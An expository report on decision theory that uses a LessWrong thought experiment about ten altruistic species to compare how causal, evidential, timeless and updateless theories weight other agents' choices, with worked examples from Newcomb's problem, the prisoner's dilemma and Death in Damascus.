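# Computing expected utility from black-box utility estimates: the probabilities that causal, timeless and updateless decision theory give to other agents' choices

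## The problem: value figures for each strategy, and no probabilities

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. In most versions, the agent first gives each possible outcome of an act a utility, a number that measures how strongly it prefers that outcome. It then averages these utilities, weighting each by the probability that the act will lead to that outcome. Briggs's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2014) defines this weighted average as the act's expected utility, and the usual advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

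Calculating expected utility requires utilities and probabilities, and decision theorists disagree mostly about the probabilities. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, an online primer, almost all decision theories use expected utility, but they differ on how likely an outcome is, given an action. For example, someone deciding whether to vote can work out what happens if only their own vote is missing, or if everyone who thinks in a similar way also stays at home, and the utilities are the same in both calculations.

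This report covers three theories that give different answers to such questions. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent weights outcomes by how likely its act is to cause them. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), it treats its choice as fixing the output of a computation that other agents may also run. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), it chooses by the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Agents following different theories can agree on every utility and still choose different acts. An example from a 2011 forum post shows how, because it gives every utility but not the probabilities of other agents' choices.

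### Ten species that never meet

On 15 November 2011 a user named Giles posted *Babyeater's dilemma* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. The title alludes to *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the opening of a science-fiction story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a human crew meets a species with a very different moral code. Giles imagines a future in which humanity has worked out its own utility function, f_0, a complete numerical statement of what it values, and S_0, the strategy that serves those values best. Humanity has also simulated the evolution of many alien worlds and found that any civilisation that learns its own utility function has one of ten, f_0 to f_9, with equal probability. Each of the ten has its own best strategy, S_0 to S_9. There is also a compromise strategy, C.

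| Strategy that a world follows | What that world is worth to species i |
|---|---|
| S_i, the best strategy for species i | 10 |
| S_j, the best strategy for some other species | 1 |
| C, the compromise | 3 |

We call each of these numbers a value figure. The figure f_i(S_j) is the amount that one world following S_j adds to the utility of species i. The figures come from a black box, meaning that humanity can use them without knowing how anyone arrived at them. Commenters on the post disagreed at first about what the f_i stood for. We use the reading that Tyrrell McAllister proposed in the thread, in which the figure doesn't depend on who lives on the world or how it came to follow its strategy.

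Giles also assumes that the species are altruistic, in the sense that each cares as much about planets it will never see as about its own, and judges both by its own values. Humanity counts a distant world that follows S_3 as worth 1, even if the inhabitants count it as worth 10. These values are fixed, so no species would adopt another's view if they met. The worlds can never make contact, because they are too far apart to see one another or are in different Everett branches, the parallel histories in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

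Finally, the values add up across worlds. If S_w is the strategy that world w follows, humanity's total is

F_0 = Σ_w f_0(S_w),

the sum of f_0 over all worlds, humanity's own included. Suppose there are ten worlds, one for each species. If every species follows its own best strategy, humanity gets 10 from its own world and 1 from each of the other nine, which makes 19. If every species compromises, humanity gets 3 from each of ten worlds, which makes 30. Every other species would count the same two totals. Giles took this to be a prisoner's dilemma with many players, "even though none of the players has any causal influence on any other", and asked whether there was a mistake somewhere.

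Several commenters objected to the premises. They argued that evolution is unlikely to produce creatures that care about invisible aliens as much as about their own kind, and that the number of possible utility functions is surely astronomical. They also argued that a compromise worth something to everybody may not exist, for example if one civilisation wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as few. A reply granted that such a compromise was far from certain, but suggested that values which grow out of evolved social norms might not be randomly distributed. These objections are fair, and anyone who proposed to act on the story would have to answer them. But the puzzle about probabilities does not depend on these premises, because it arises wherever agents who cannot communicate would all gain if all of them gave something up.

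### Why this is a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve a short one. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves the longest sentence. Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), states the structure as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone (the "temptation"), R the reward when both cooperate, P the punishment when both defect, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, which means it gives a higher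 payoff whatever the other player does.

For games with many players Kuhn gives three conditions, due to Molander, and the ten-species example satisfies all of them. Let k be the number of other species that compromise. Humanity then gets 12 + 2k if it compromises and 19 + 2k if it does not. Both amounts rise with k, as the first condition requires. Selfishness beats compromise by 7 at every value of k, so it strictly dominates, which is the second. The third is that the sum of all the players' utilities must rise whenever one more of them cooperates. A species that switches to C loses 7 by its own lights and gives each of the nine others 2 more, a net gain of 11. (Adding up the utilities of different species presupposes a common scale. The example's symmetrical figures invite one, but nothing in the story guarantees it.)

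The dilemma arises only when there are at least five worlds. With N worlds, each home to a different species, general compromise gives each species 3N and general selfishness gives it N + 9. With two worlds, those figures are 6 and 11, so no species would have reason to regret being selfish. A species that compromises gives up a lot on its own world in return for small improvements on many worlds it will never visit, so whether compromise is worthwhile depends on how many other species compromise when it does.

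### Newcomb's problem and two meanings of "if"

Dominance reasoning, which seems to argue conclusively for selfishness, can go wrong. Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised 2024) describes a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. An expected utility therefore has to use the probability of each state of the world if the agent performs the act, which Weirich writes as P(S if A), where S is the state and A the act. How one reads the "if" makes little difference for the student, but in other cases it determines which act has the highest expected utility.

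Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome by its ordinary conditional probability, given that you perform the act. CDT weights each outcome by how likely it would be if you performed the act, counting only the act's causal effects. The standard case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both.

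CDT recommends taking both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and taking both leaves you with $1,000 more whatever it contains. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. In his lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz calculates that, for an agent who is 95 per cent confident in the prediction, taking one box has an expected value of 950,000 and taking both has an expected value of 51,000. People who take one box point out that they end up rich. Their opponents reply that the money was already in the box and the choice did not put it there. Schwarz remarks that after more than fifty years, philosophers are nowhere near agreement.

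Taking one box can be better even if the predictor is much less than 95 per cent accurate. If the million is there with probability q_1 when you take one box and q_2 when you take both, then one box is worth 1,000,000 q_1 and two boxes are worth 1,000 + 1,000,000 q_2. Taking one is therefore better exactly when q_1 − q_2 exceeds 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both, any accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough.

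David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) argues that one good way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of that person in a replica of the predicament and see what the replica does. A fellow prisoner who thinks as you do is such a replica, and their choice serves as the prediction. In Schwarz's numerical version, both suspects get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other gets eight years. You are 80 per cent confident that your partner will do whatever you do. On the evidential reading, the expected sentence is 2.4 years for silence and 4 for confession, so EDT recommends silence. CDT recommends confession however confident you are, because your choice has no effect on your partner's.

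### The calculation with one world of each species

The same treatment applies to the ten-species example. Each of the nine other species is a counterpart, an agent whose choice affects humanity's utility but whom humanity cannot causally influence. Assume that every species either compromises or follows its own best strategy. Let q_C be the probability that a given counterpart compromises if humanity does, and q_S the probability that it compromises if humanity follows S_0. For now, assume that both probabilities are the same for all nine counterparts, and leave the meaning of "if" open.

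If humanity compromises, its own world is worth 3. Each counterpart is worth 3 with probability q_C and 1 otherwise, which comes to 1 + 2q_C on average. So

EU(C) = 3 + 9(1 + 2q_C) = 12 + 18q_C.

If humanity follows S_0, its own world is worth 10 and each counterpart 1 + 2q_S:

EU(S_0) = 10 + 9(1 + 2q_S) = 19 + 18q_S.

This holds whether or not the nine counterparts choose independently. The values add, so the expected total depends only on the probability for each world taken separately.

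Compromise has the higher expected utility when 18q_C − 18q_S is greater than 7. Writing d for the difference q_C − q_S, the condition is

d > 7/18, or about 0.39.

This difference may be called the dependence of a counterpart's choice on humanity's, although the word does not imply that one causes the other. Giles's totals are the two ends of the scale. If the other species are certain to do whatever humanity does, q_C is 1, q_S is 0, and the comparison is between 30 and 19.

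A high probability that others will compromise does not in itself give humanity a reason to compromise. Suppose humanity is 95 per cent sure that each counterpart will compromise, and would be just as sure whatever it did itself. Then C is worth 29.1 and S_0 is worth 36.1. If humanity is instead certain that every counterpart will be selfish, the values are 12 and 19. The gap is 7 in both cases, because the others' choices add the same amount to both strategies. One commenter in the thread made a similar point, saying that species that cooperate regardless of your decision are irrelevant to it, and that only those that cooperate on condition that you do can give you a reason to cooperate. Even some dependence may be too little. If q_C is 0.9 and q_S is 0.6, humanity does better to be selfish, by 29.8 to 28.2. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, it does better to compromise, by 24.6 to 24.4, although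 the other species are less likely to compromise than before.

The threshold depends on the value figures. A commenter in the thread suggested a harsher variant in which another species' best strategy is worth 0 to you instead of 1. Each counterpart that compromises then adds 3 to your value instead of 2, and the dependence needed for compromise falls to 7/27, about 0.26.

### Ten worlds drawn at random

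Giles's total of 19 assumes exactly one world of each species. The post never states this, but it does state that a civilisation is equally likely to have any of the ten utility functions. If each world's utility function is drawn independently, the odds are about 2,800 to 1 against the nine other worlds being the nine other species. Typically some species will be missing and others will occur more than once, and on average 0.9 of the nine other worlds will share humanity's values.

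That makes a selfish universe a good deal less bad for humanity. A world of unknown species that follows its own best strategy is worth 10 to humanity with probability one tenth and 1 with probability nine tenths, an average of 1.9. Universal selfishness therefore yields

10 + 9 × 1.9 = 27.1,

while universal compromise still yields 30. A gap of 11 between the two outcomes has shrunk to 2.9.

It also makes each counterpart's compromise less valuable. When an alien world switches to C, humanity gains 2; when a world that shares humanity's values does so, humanity loses 7. The average effect is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 7 = 1.1. The two expected utilities become

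EU(C) = 3 + 9(1.9 + 1.1q_C) = 20.1 + 9.9q_C,

EU(S_0) = 10 + 9(1.9 + 1.1q_S) = 27.1 + 9.9q_S,

and compromise wins only if d exceeds 7/9.9, or about 0.71. A dependence of one half, which would justify compromise among ten different species, is not enough here.

| Case | Sure cost of cooperating | Gain if d were 1 | Dependence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
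| Ten worlds, one of each species | 7 | 18 | 0.39 |
| Ten worlds, species at random | 7 | 9.9 | 0.71 |

In all three cases, cooperation is better when the dependence d, multiplied by the gain from full dependence, exceeds the certain loss from cooperating. With n counterparts of random species, d must exceed 7/(1.1n). This threshold is above 1 for six counterparts, so compromise loses even at full dependence, but it falls to about 0.064 for 99. This assumes that d is the same for every counterpart, which is doubtful when some share humanity's values and others do not.

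The figure of 1.9 also came up in the thread, in reply to a commenter who thought a compromise need only be worth more than 1 to everyone. The commenter had divided the 10 that a species gets from its own best strategy by the number of species. The reply put the cutoff at 1.9, because a species also gets 1 from each world that follows another species' best strategy. That is correct if there is one world of each species, since 19 divided by ten worlds is 1.9. If the ten worlds are random, it is correct only for a species that ignores which world is its own. Humanity knows that at least one of the ten worlds has human values, which raises the selfish total from 10 × 1.9 = 19 to 27.1. A compromise must then be worth more than 2.71 to beat universal selfishness, and Giles's value of 3 is only slightly higher. UDT differs from the more familiar theories on whether an agent should use what it knows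 about its own position when making such a choice.

### The missing numbers

None of this determines q_C or q_S. McAllister raised this problem in the thread as a question about the "probability weights" for the other species' possible choices: how likely is another species to produce a world that follows the compromise strategy, given that we do? Two people could agree on every value figure in the example, the number of worlds and the frequency of each species, and still disagree about what humanity should do because they assign different weights.

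As Giles describes them, humanity's simulations would not settle the disagreement, because they show which values civilisations end up with but not which strategies they then choose. More detailed simulations might reveal that, say, 60 per cent of civilisations compromise. This single overall rate would be compatible with a dependence of zero, in which case humanity should follow S_0, and with a dependence large enough to make C the better choice. The decision depends on how the rate differs between the cases where humanity does and does not compromise, and humanity will be in only one of them.

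It is unclear even what kind of fact would make one answer correct. Leslie (1991) imagines a perfect double in a causally separate half of the universe, who is bound to throw a stone if Leslie does. Leslie says that throwing a stone "quasi-causes" the double's throw, and holds that quasi-causing something, though not true causation, is just as good a way to make sure it gets done. Someone who agrees, and who thinks the aliens are enough like us, will set q_C close to 1 and q_S close to 0. Someone who thinks that only true causation should count will set q_C equal to q_S, even for the double.

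## What a black-box value figure contains and what it omits

The ten-species example lacks probability weights only if its value figures don't already include them, and the notation f_i(S_j) leaves some doubt about that. For example, f_0(C) = 3 could be the utility of a complete outcome, meaning a whole history of the universe that settles everything humanity cares about. It could be the part of such a utility that a single world contributes. Or it could be the expected utility of choosing C, which is already a probability-weighted average over everything that might happen if humanity chose C.

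If the figures are expected utilities, there is no dilemma. Humanity compares 10 with 3 and chooses S_0, because both numbers already include the effect of whatever the aliens might do. If they are utilities of complete outcomes, the post has far too few. It lists eleven for each species, but ten worlds that each either compromise or follow their own best strategy make 2^10 = 1,024 possible universes, and if every world can follow any of the eleven strategies, there are 11^10, or about 26 billion. Giles also stipulates that the figures for two planets can be added, which would make no sense if each figure described a whole universe. The remaining reading is that each figure is one part of a total.

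Even a part of a total must cover everything the species cares about in its world. One commenter on *Babyeater's dilemma* imagined a species that refuses on principle to cooperate in any prisoner's dilemma with another species. Such a species might value a world that follows C less if it had itself given way there, so one figure for C would not be enough. Philosophers disagree about how finely to distinguish outcomes. John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different exactly when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Schwarz objects that an agent may prefer one outcome to another even when rationality requires indifference. Tyrrell McAllister's reading avoids the difficulty by stipulating that a world's figure is the same whoever produced it.

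### The objection and its retraction

McAllister was answering a commenter who had taken the figures to be expected utilities. The commenter read every strategy on the list as one that humanity was following, so S_2 meant the strategy by which humanity would best serve the second alien species. The commenter argued that an agent by convention maximises its own expected utility, and that CDT, TDT and UDT differ over how to compute it. On this view, the right question about the ten species was "How should you compute your expected utility?", which nobody could answer because the f_i were given as black boxes. The commenter added in a parenthesis that one could instead treat the estimate of utility as the black box, and then consider various ways of constructing an expected utility from it.

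McAllister replied that Giles seemed to be doing just that. The post calls the f_i utility functions, not expected utility functions, and each figure is a term in a total. On this reading, Giles is asking which probability weights to use when combining the terms.

The commenter agreed and retracted the objection, saying it had missed the point of the post, which set out an ordinary game-theory payoff matrix. The commenter then wrote the total as a sum over planets and restated the problem as one in which humanity controls its own strategy and wants to maximise the expected value of F_0. In that form, the problem is only as underdetermined as the prisoner's dilemma. Against a program that always cooperates or always defects, d is zero and defecting is still the better choice.

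The retraction concerned what Giles's figures were. It did not withdraw the commenter's more general claim that an expected utility given as a black box doesn't show how anyone computed it. McAllister's question about the weights is also very similar to the one the commenter had wanted to ask.

### Utilities of lotteries and utilities of outcomes

The mistake is easy to make because "utility function" has more than one meaning, as the commenter pointed out. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern start from preferences among lotteries, which are lists of prizes with a probability for each. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them, and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. A distant world that is equally likely to be worth 3 or 1 to humanity is then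 a lottery with a utility of 2. That 2 is a valid utility, even though it was calculated using probabilities. A commenter on *Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, a LessWrong post about representing preferences, notes that the probabilities are given in this framework.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) separates probabilities, which belong to possible states of the world, from utilities, which belong to the consequences an act has in each state. For the ten species, a state could be one combination of the nine counterparts' choices, and the consequence would be the total F_0. But Savage gives each state the same probability whichever act is chosen, so defining states this way makes q_C equal q_S. Letting them differ requires describing the states differently or using another formula.

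Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) uses another formula. Jeffrey assigns values to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does, and the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ_S P(S | A) V(S & A),

the average value of the states S, weighted by their probabilities conditional on the act. The value of an act is therefore itself a conditional expectation. So is V(S & A), unless S and A together settle everything the agent cares about. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) connect this approach with Savage's by using "comprehensive" states that include the consequence. In Savage's model, fixing an act ties each state to a consequence and so makes the states comprehensive. Samet and Schmeidler show that if judgements of how desirable events are satisfy certain axioms, conditional expected utility represents them.

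Vladimir Nesov's *Bayesian Utility* (2009) writes expected utility in a form that shows how thoroughly the ingredients can mix. Rescale the utilities so that their average over all outcomes is 1, and multiply each outcome's probability by its utility. Let P(A) be the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes in A, and Q(A) the sum of the products. Then

EU(A) = Q(A)/P(A).

Someone who knows only that the ratio is 1.5 cannot tell whether Q and P are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.3 and 0.2.

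Causal decision theory has the same ambiguity. David Lewis's version averages a quantity U(K & A) over hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. Weirich points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this U can itself be an average over factors the agent may influence. Allan Gibbard and William Harper start from the desirability of maximally specific outcomes and use it to calculate both an evidential and a causal expected utility. A total such as F_0 can be used in the same way as this desirability, because people who disagree about the probabilities can still accept it.

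### Recovering the weights from an average

Suppose humanity has a different black box, which returns one number for each option, already averaged over what the aliens might do. It returns 21 for C and 28 for S_0. At least two sets of payoffs and probabilities would produce those numbers.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a distant world that compromises | 3 | 3 |
| Value of a distant world that follows its own best strategy | 1 | 0 |
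| Probability that a counterpart compromises, whatever humanity does | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Average value of a distant world | 2 | 2 |
| Number for C | 3 + 18 = 21 | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Number for S_0 | 10 + 18 = 28 | 10 + 18 = 28 |

Now suppose humanity becomes convinced that the box used the wrong probabilities, and that humanity's compromising adds 1/3 to the probability that each counterpart compromises. The value of S_0 stays at 28. In version 1, the probability given C rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and C is worth 27, so humanity should still follow S_0. In version 2, it rises from 2/3 to 1, and C is worth 30, so humanity should compromise. The box's two numbers and humanity's correction are the same in both versions, but the right choice differs, and humanity can't tell from the box's output which version is true.

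Knowing the payoffs would remove the difficulty. If a distant world is worth 3 or 1, then 21 = 12 + 18q, so q is 1/2, and humanity can replace it with a better probability. If the counterparts have different probabilities, q is only their average, which is enough here because the values add. So a decision theory can be applied to figures for each combination of choices, but not to a figure that someone has already averaged over the counterparts' choices and supplied without the payoffs.

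Averaging over uncertain outcomes may be harmless when every decision theory gives those outcomes the same probabilities. For example, S_0 might depend on an untried technology that is equally likely to work or fail, and humanity's own world might be worth 20 if it works and 0 if it fails. A figure of 10 is then already an expected value, but if every theory assigns those equal chances, the figure can be used under each of them without separating the two outcomes.

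Humanity's preferences alone can't reveal the weights either. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* shows that infinitely many probability assignments fit the same preferences in Savage's model, because a change in the utilities can offset a change in the probabilities. For example, a universe might contain only humanity and one counterpart, which compromises with probability 1/2. If C is worth 6 when the counterpart compromises and 4 when it doesn't, and S_0 is worth 13 and 11 in the same two cases, the averages are 5 and 12. Suppose the probability is 3/4 instead, every utility in the first case is divided by 1.5, and every utility in the second is doubled. C is then worth 4 or 8 and S_0 about 8.67 or 22, but the averages are still 5 and 12. The average for any other act would also stay the same.

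In Savage's model, the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state selects one of these assignments, but the paper points out that the axioms don't imply this assumption. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy*, asks why people have the division into probability and utility that they do, when so many others would fit. In the ten-species example, the division is fixed by stipulating the value figures. A world that follows C adds 3 whatever the other worlds do, so nobody can rescale the utilities to suit a preferred probability, and people who disagree about d have a real disagreement.

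### What additivity contributes

With additivity, humanity doesn't need a table of values for all 1,024 universes. Each further compromise also adds 2 to humanity's utility, however many other worlds compromise, so only the difference between q_C and q_S matters. Giles says that additivity just makes things easier and that the problem will still apply where additivity fails. That is true in some cases, but in others the problem becomes a different one.

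Suppose that the compromise works only if it is unanimous. A world that follows C is worth 3 to every species if all ten worlds follow it, and 1 otherwise. If humanity compromises, it gets 30 if all nine others do too and 10 if any does not. If it follows S_0, it gets 19 whatever the others do. Compromise is then better if the probability that all nine others compromise exceeds 0.45.

Suppose each of the nine counterparts compromises with probability 0.9, regardless of what humanity does. If they choose independently, the probability that they all compromise is 0.9^9, or about 0.39, and C is worth 17.7. If they are certain to choose alike, that probability is 0.9, and C is worth 28. Humanity therefore needs to know how the counterparts' choices are correlated, as well as the probability for each world.

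Compromise can also now beat S_0 even if the other planets' choices don't depend on humanity's. In this example d is zero, but S_0 no longer dominates compromise. Humanity faces a coordination problem, in which confidence that the others will compromise is itself a reason to join them. The idea of a value figure has to change too. McAllister defined it as the amount one more planet adds while the other planets' strategies stay the same, but without additivity this amount depends on what those strategies are.

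### Where altruism belongs

Humanity's concern for distant worlds is already included in its value figures. If it cared only about its own world, C would be worth 3 and S_0 would be worth 10, whatever the aliens did. In the condition for compromise, 18d > 7, the 18 comes from altruism, while d comes from a view about how the aliens' choices are related to humanity's. Someone who raises d because humanity ought to be generous counts the generosity twice. At d = 0.3, 18d is 5.4, which is less than 7, so humanity should follow S_0. Raising d to 0.5 out of goodwill would reverse the answer, although the aliens would be no more likely to reciprocate.

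The retracted comment also made this point, and the misreading doesn't affect it. The commenter wrote that altruistic agents have their altruism in their utility functions, and that the cooperation TDT and UDT make possible "is not about helping the other". An agent following either theory cooperates because its own expected utility is higher when it considers how the other agent's choice is linked to its own.

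Altruism can remove a prisoner's dilemma. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky calls the usual picture of the game "fake", because the stated payoffs are not the true ones for a player who cares about the other prisoner. In his matrix, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Suppose these numbers measured only each player's own welfare, and each player valued the other's welfare at a fraction w of their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating would be worth 3 + 3w and defecting would be worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating would be worth 5w and defecting would be worth 2 + 2w. In both cases, cooperating is better if w exceeds two thirds, so this result requires no assumption about how the other player thinks.

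The species are altruistic in an unusual way, because each judges distant worlds by its own values. One commenter felt that if a distant world has the utility function f_2 and follows S_2, humans should care more about f_2(S_2), which is 10, than about f_0(S_2), which is 1. If humanity scored every distant world entirely by its inhabitants' values, universal selfishness would be worth 100 to it, and universal compromise would still be worth 30. If humanity instead gives the inhabitants' score a weight m and its own score 1 − m, a distant selfish world is worth 1 + 9m, and m need only exceed 11/81, or about 14 per cent, for universal selfishness to be worth more than universal compromise.

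Another commenter would choose the compromise even after learning that the aliens would not, because they see no reason to think that humans are right and the other species wrong. On Giles's figures, that means accepting 12 instead of 19. The commenter evidently values something that f_0 leaves out, such as impartiality between the species, and isn't making a mistake about probability. That value should be represented by changing f_0.

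Another agent's altruism is different because it can be evidence about what that agent will do. A reader of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* commented that a player who cares nothing about your outcome is more likely to defect. Humanity may reasonably use such evidence to estimate q_C and q_S, but the evidence favours compromise only if it raises d.

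## Causal decision theory: the same probability whatever you choose

Causal decision theory requires q_C and q_S to be equal in the ten-species example, though it leaves much else about the missing weights open. This requirement comes from how its founders read the "if" in "the probability that the aliens compromise if we do". Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates two readings with Nazi Germany's attempt to develop nuclear weapons. If the attempt had succeeded in 1944, Hitler would probably have used the weapons. But if we learned that it did succeed, we would conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped him, since we know he never used any. CDT evaluates acts by the first kind of supposition, in which we imagine one event being different and follow its effects forward. EDT uses the second, adding a fact to what we already believe.

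### Two formulas

The standard early statement of the theory is by Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A rational person making a major decision, Gibbard and Harper write, asks of each act what would happen if they performed it. Their formula uses the probabilities of the possible answers:

EU(A) = Σ_O P(A □→ O) D(O).

Here A □→ O stands for the sentence "if I did A, the outcome would be O", and D(O) is the desirability of that outcome.

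David Lewis, in his 1981 version, calls each hypothesis K about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's act a dependency hypothesis, and makes each one as specific as possible. The agent cannot choose which of these hypotheses is true, so it gives each one its unconditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ_K P(K) U(K & A).

To use the formula, you list the possible states of the things you can't influence and assign each a probability, without conditioning on the act you are evaluating. Then you work out what the act would be worth in each state and take the average, weighted by those probabilities.

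The formulas agree when there is always a definite fact about what each act would lead to, but they can disagree when there is no such fact. Gallow gives an example in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. You may pay $100 for a bet on a coin toss that returns $1 if you win. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Both sentences get probability zero, so the first formula wrongly values the bet at zero. Lewis avoided this by using hypotheses about the chances each act would produce. He thought that causal theorists differed mainly in "emphasis and formulation". In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls finding this view too ecumenical.

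The differences don't affect the ten species. Each hypothesis specifies which of the nine counterparts compromise, so there are 2^9 = 512 of them. Their probabilities don't depend on humanity's act, so a single q replaces both q_C and q_S in the earlier totals:

EU(C) = 12 + 18q,

EU(S_0) = 19 + 18q.

Selfishness wins by 7 at every value of q, and it wins by the same margin if the ten worlds are drawn at random.

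The same result holds in versions of CDT that don't use Lewis's hypotheses. Fusco states the general condition: if you are certain that a state is causally independent of all your available acts, its probability on the supposition of any of those acts equals its unconditional probability. Without that certainty, the two probabilities can differ. For example, humanity might give a 10 per cent chance to an unknown signal that would make every other species compromise if humanity did. But d would then be at most 0.1, far below the 7/18 that compromise requires, and Giles rules out such signals.

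Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents who know that they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The paper represents CDT with a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent cuts the arrows leading into its own action, sets that action by hand and traces the consequences. No arrow connects the two players' actions, so the other player cooperates with the same probability p whichever act the agent evaluates. Cooperating is therefore worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1.

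### When the size of the probability matters

Nobody needs to know q or p in these examples, but p matters in a game where two players get 4 each if both cooperate, a lone cooperator gets 0, and a defector gets 3 whatever the other player does. Neither act dominates. Cooperation is worth 4p and defection is worth 3, so a causal agent cooperates only if p exceeds 0.75. CDT requires the agent to use the same p for both acts, but it doesn't specify its value.

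This can lead to odd results. A causal agent that is 80 per cent sure a stranger will cooperate should cooperate, because its expected utility is 3.2 if it cooperates and 3 if it defects. If the same agent faces a perfect copy of itself and p is one half, it should defect, because the expected utility of cooperating is then only 2. Under EDT it would cooperate with the copy, because the copy is certain to cooperate if the agent does.

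The agent might take p from population frequencies. If humanity's simulations showed that 60 per cent of civilisations compromise, a causal agent could set q to 0.6 without needing to know how the rate varies with humanity's own choice. The difficulty is deciding which population to use. In the two-player game, perhaps 80 per cent of all players cooperate but only half of those who have studied decision theory do. The first figure favours cooperation and the second favours defection. If both players have studied decision theory, they should presumably use the second.

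Another source is equilibrium reasoning. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The two-player game has one equilibrium in which both cooperate, one in which both defect, and one in which each cooperates with probability 0.75 and is indifferent between the two acts. So p could be 1, 0 or 0.75, and the agent needs some further reason to expect one of these. In the ten-species example, the only equilibrium is the one in which everyone is selfish. A commenter on *Babyeater's dilemma* noted that aliens who were causal decision theorists would have to choose the selfish strategy. If humanity knew that all the aliens were causal decision theorists, q would be 0.

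The agent could also use a prediction of its own choice. Suppose you think your counterpart in the two-player game will do the same as you with probability 0.9, whichever act you choose. If r is your current probability that you will cooperate, then

p = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.8r,

and cooperation is better when r is above 0.8125. If you start out undecided, with r at one half, p is also one half and defection looks better. As you lean towards defecting, p falls towards 0.1 and defection looks better still. But if you start out 90 per cent sure that you will cooperate, p is 0.82 and cooperation is worth 3.28. As you become more certain, p rises to 0.9 and cooperation to 3.6. CDT permits both lines of reasoning, since each uses the same p for both acts at every moment.

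Isaac Levi denied that an agent may reason like this, because he held that agents have no probabilities for their own acts while deliberating. According to Weirich's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may have such probabilities, although CDT doesn't need them. EDT needs them because the usual definition of the probability of a state given an act divides by the probability of the act.

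### Choices that undermine themselves

Self-prediction reinforced both choices in the last example, but it can also undermine them. In a story that Gibbard and Harper used, a man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death, who predicts well, has already predicted where he will be. The more the man expects to be in one city, the safer the other looks.

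He could refuse to update on his own deliberation. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* supposes that he would ordinarily have had a 0.01 per cent chance of travelling to Aleppo. He concludes that Damascus is 99.99 per cent likely to be fatal, and flees. This lets him decide quickly, but his calculation is wrong because once he has decided to leave, he has strong evidence that Death is waiting in Aleppo.

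Brian Skyrms instead treats deliberation as a process in which the agent calculates expected utilities with its current probabilities, shifts towards the acts that look better, and recalculates. In an example of Schwarz's, you may take one of three boxes, and a demon has filled two of them according to its prediction of your choice.

| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
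|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If you think the three predictions equally likely, red is worth about £103 and the others £100. But once you lean strongly towards red, you should expect the demon to have predicted red, and green becomes better. If you adjust gradually, and always treat your inclinations as the best guide to the prediction, you end up two-thirds inclined to take red and one-third inclined to take green. Both are then worth £110, so you have no reason to adjust further.

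The corresponding resting point for the man in Damascus is an even split. Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012) both accept that rational deliberation can end in such a distribution over acts, and that the agent may regret whichever act follows. Arntzenius, unlike Joyce, thinks this regret counts against the rationality of the act. Other philosophers, including Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood, hold that deliberation ought to settle on an act. Schwarz notes that in some problems even indecision has no stable state.

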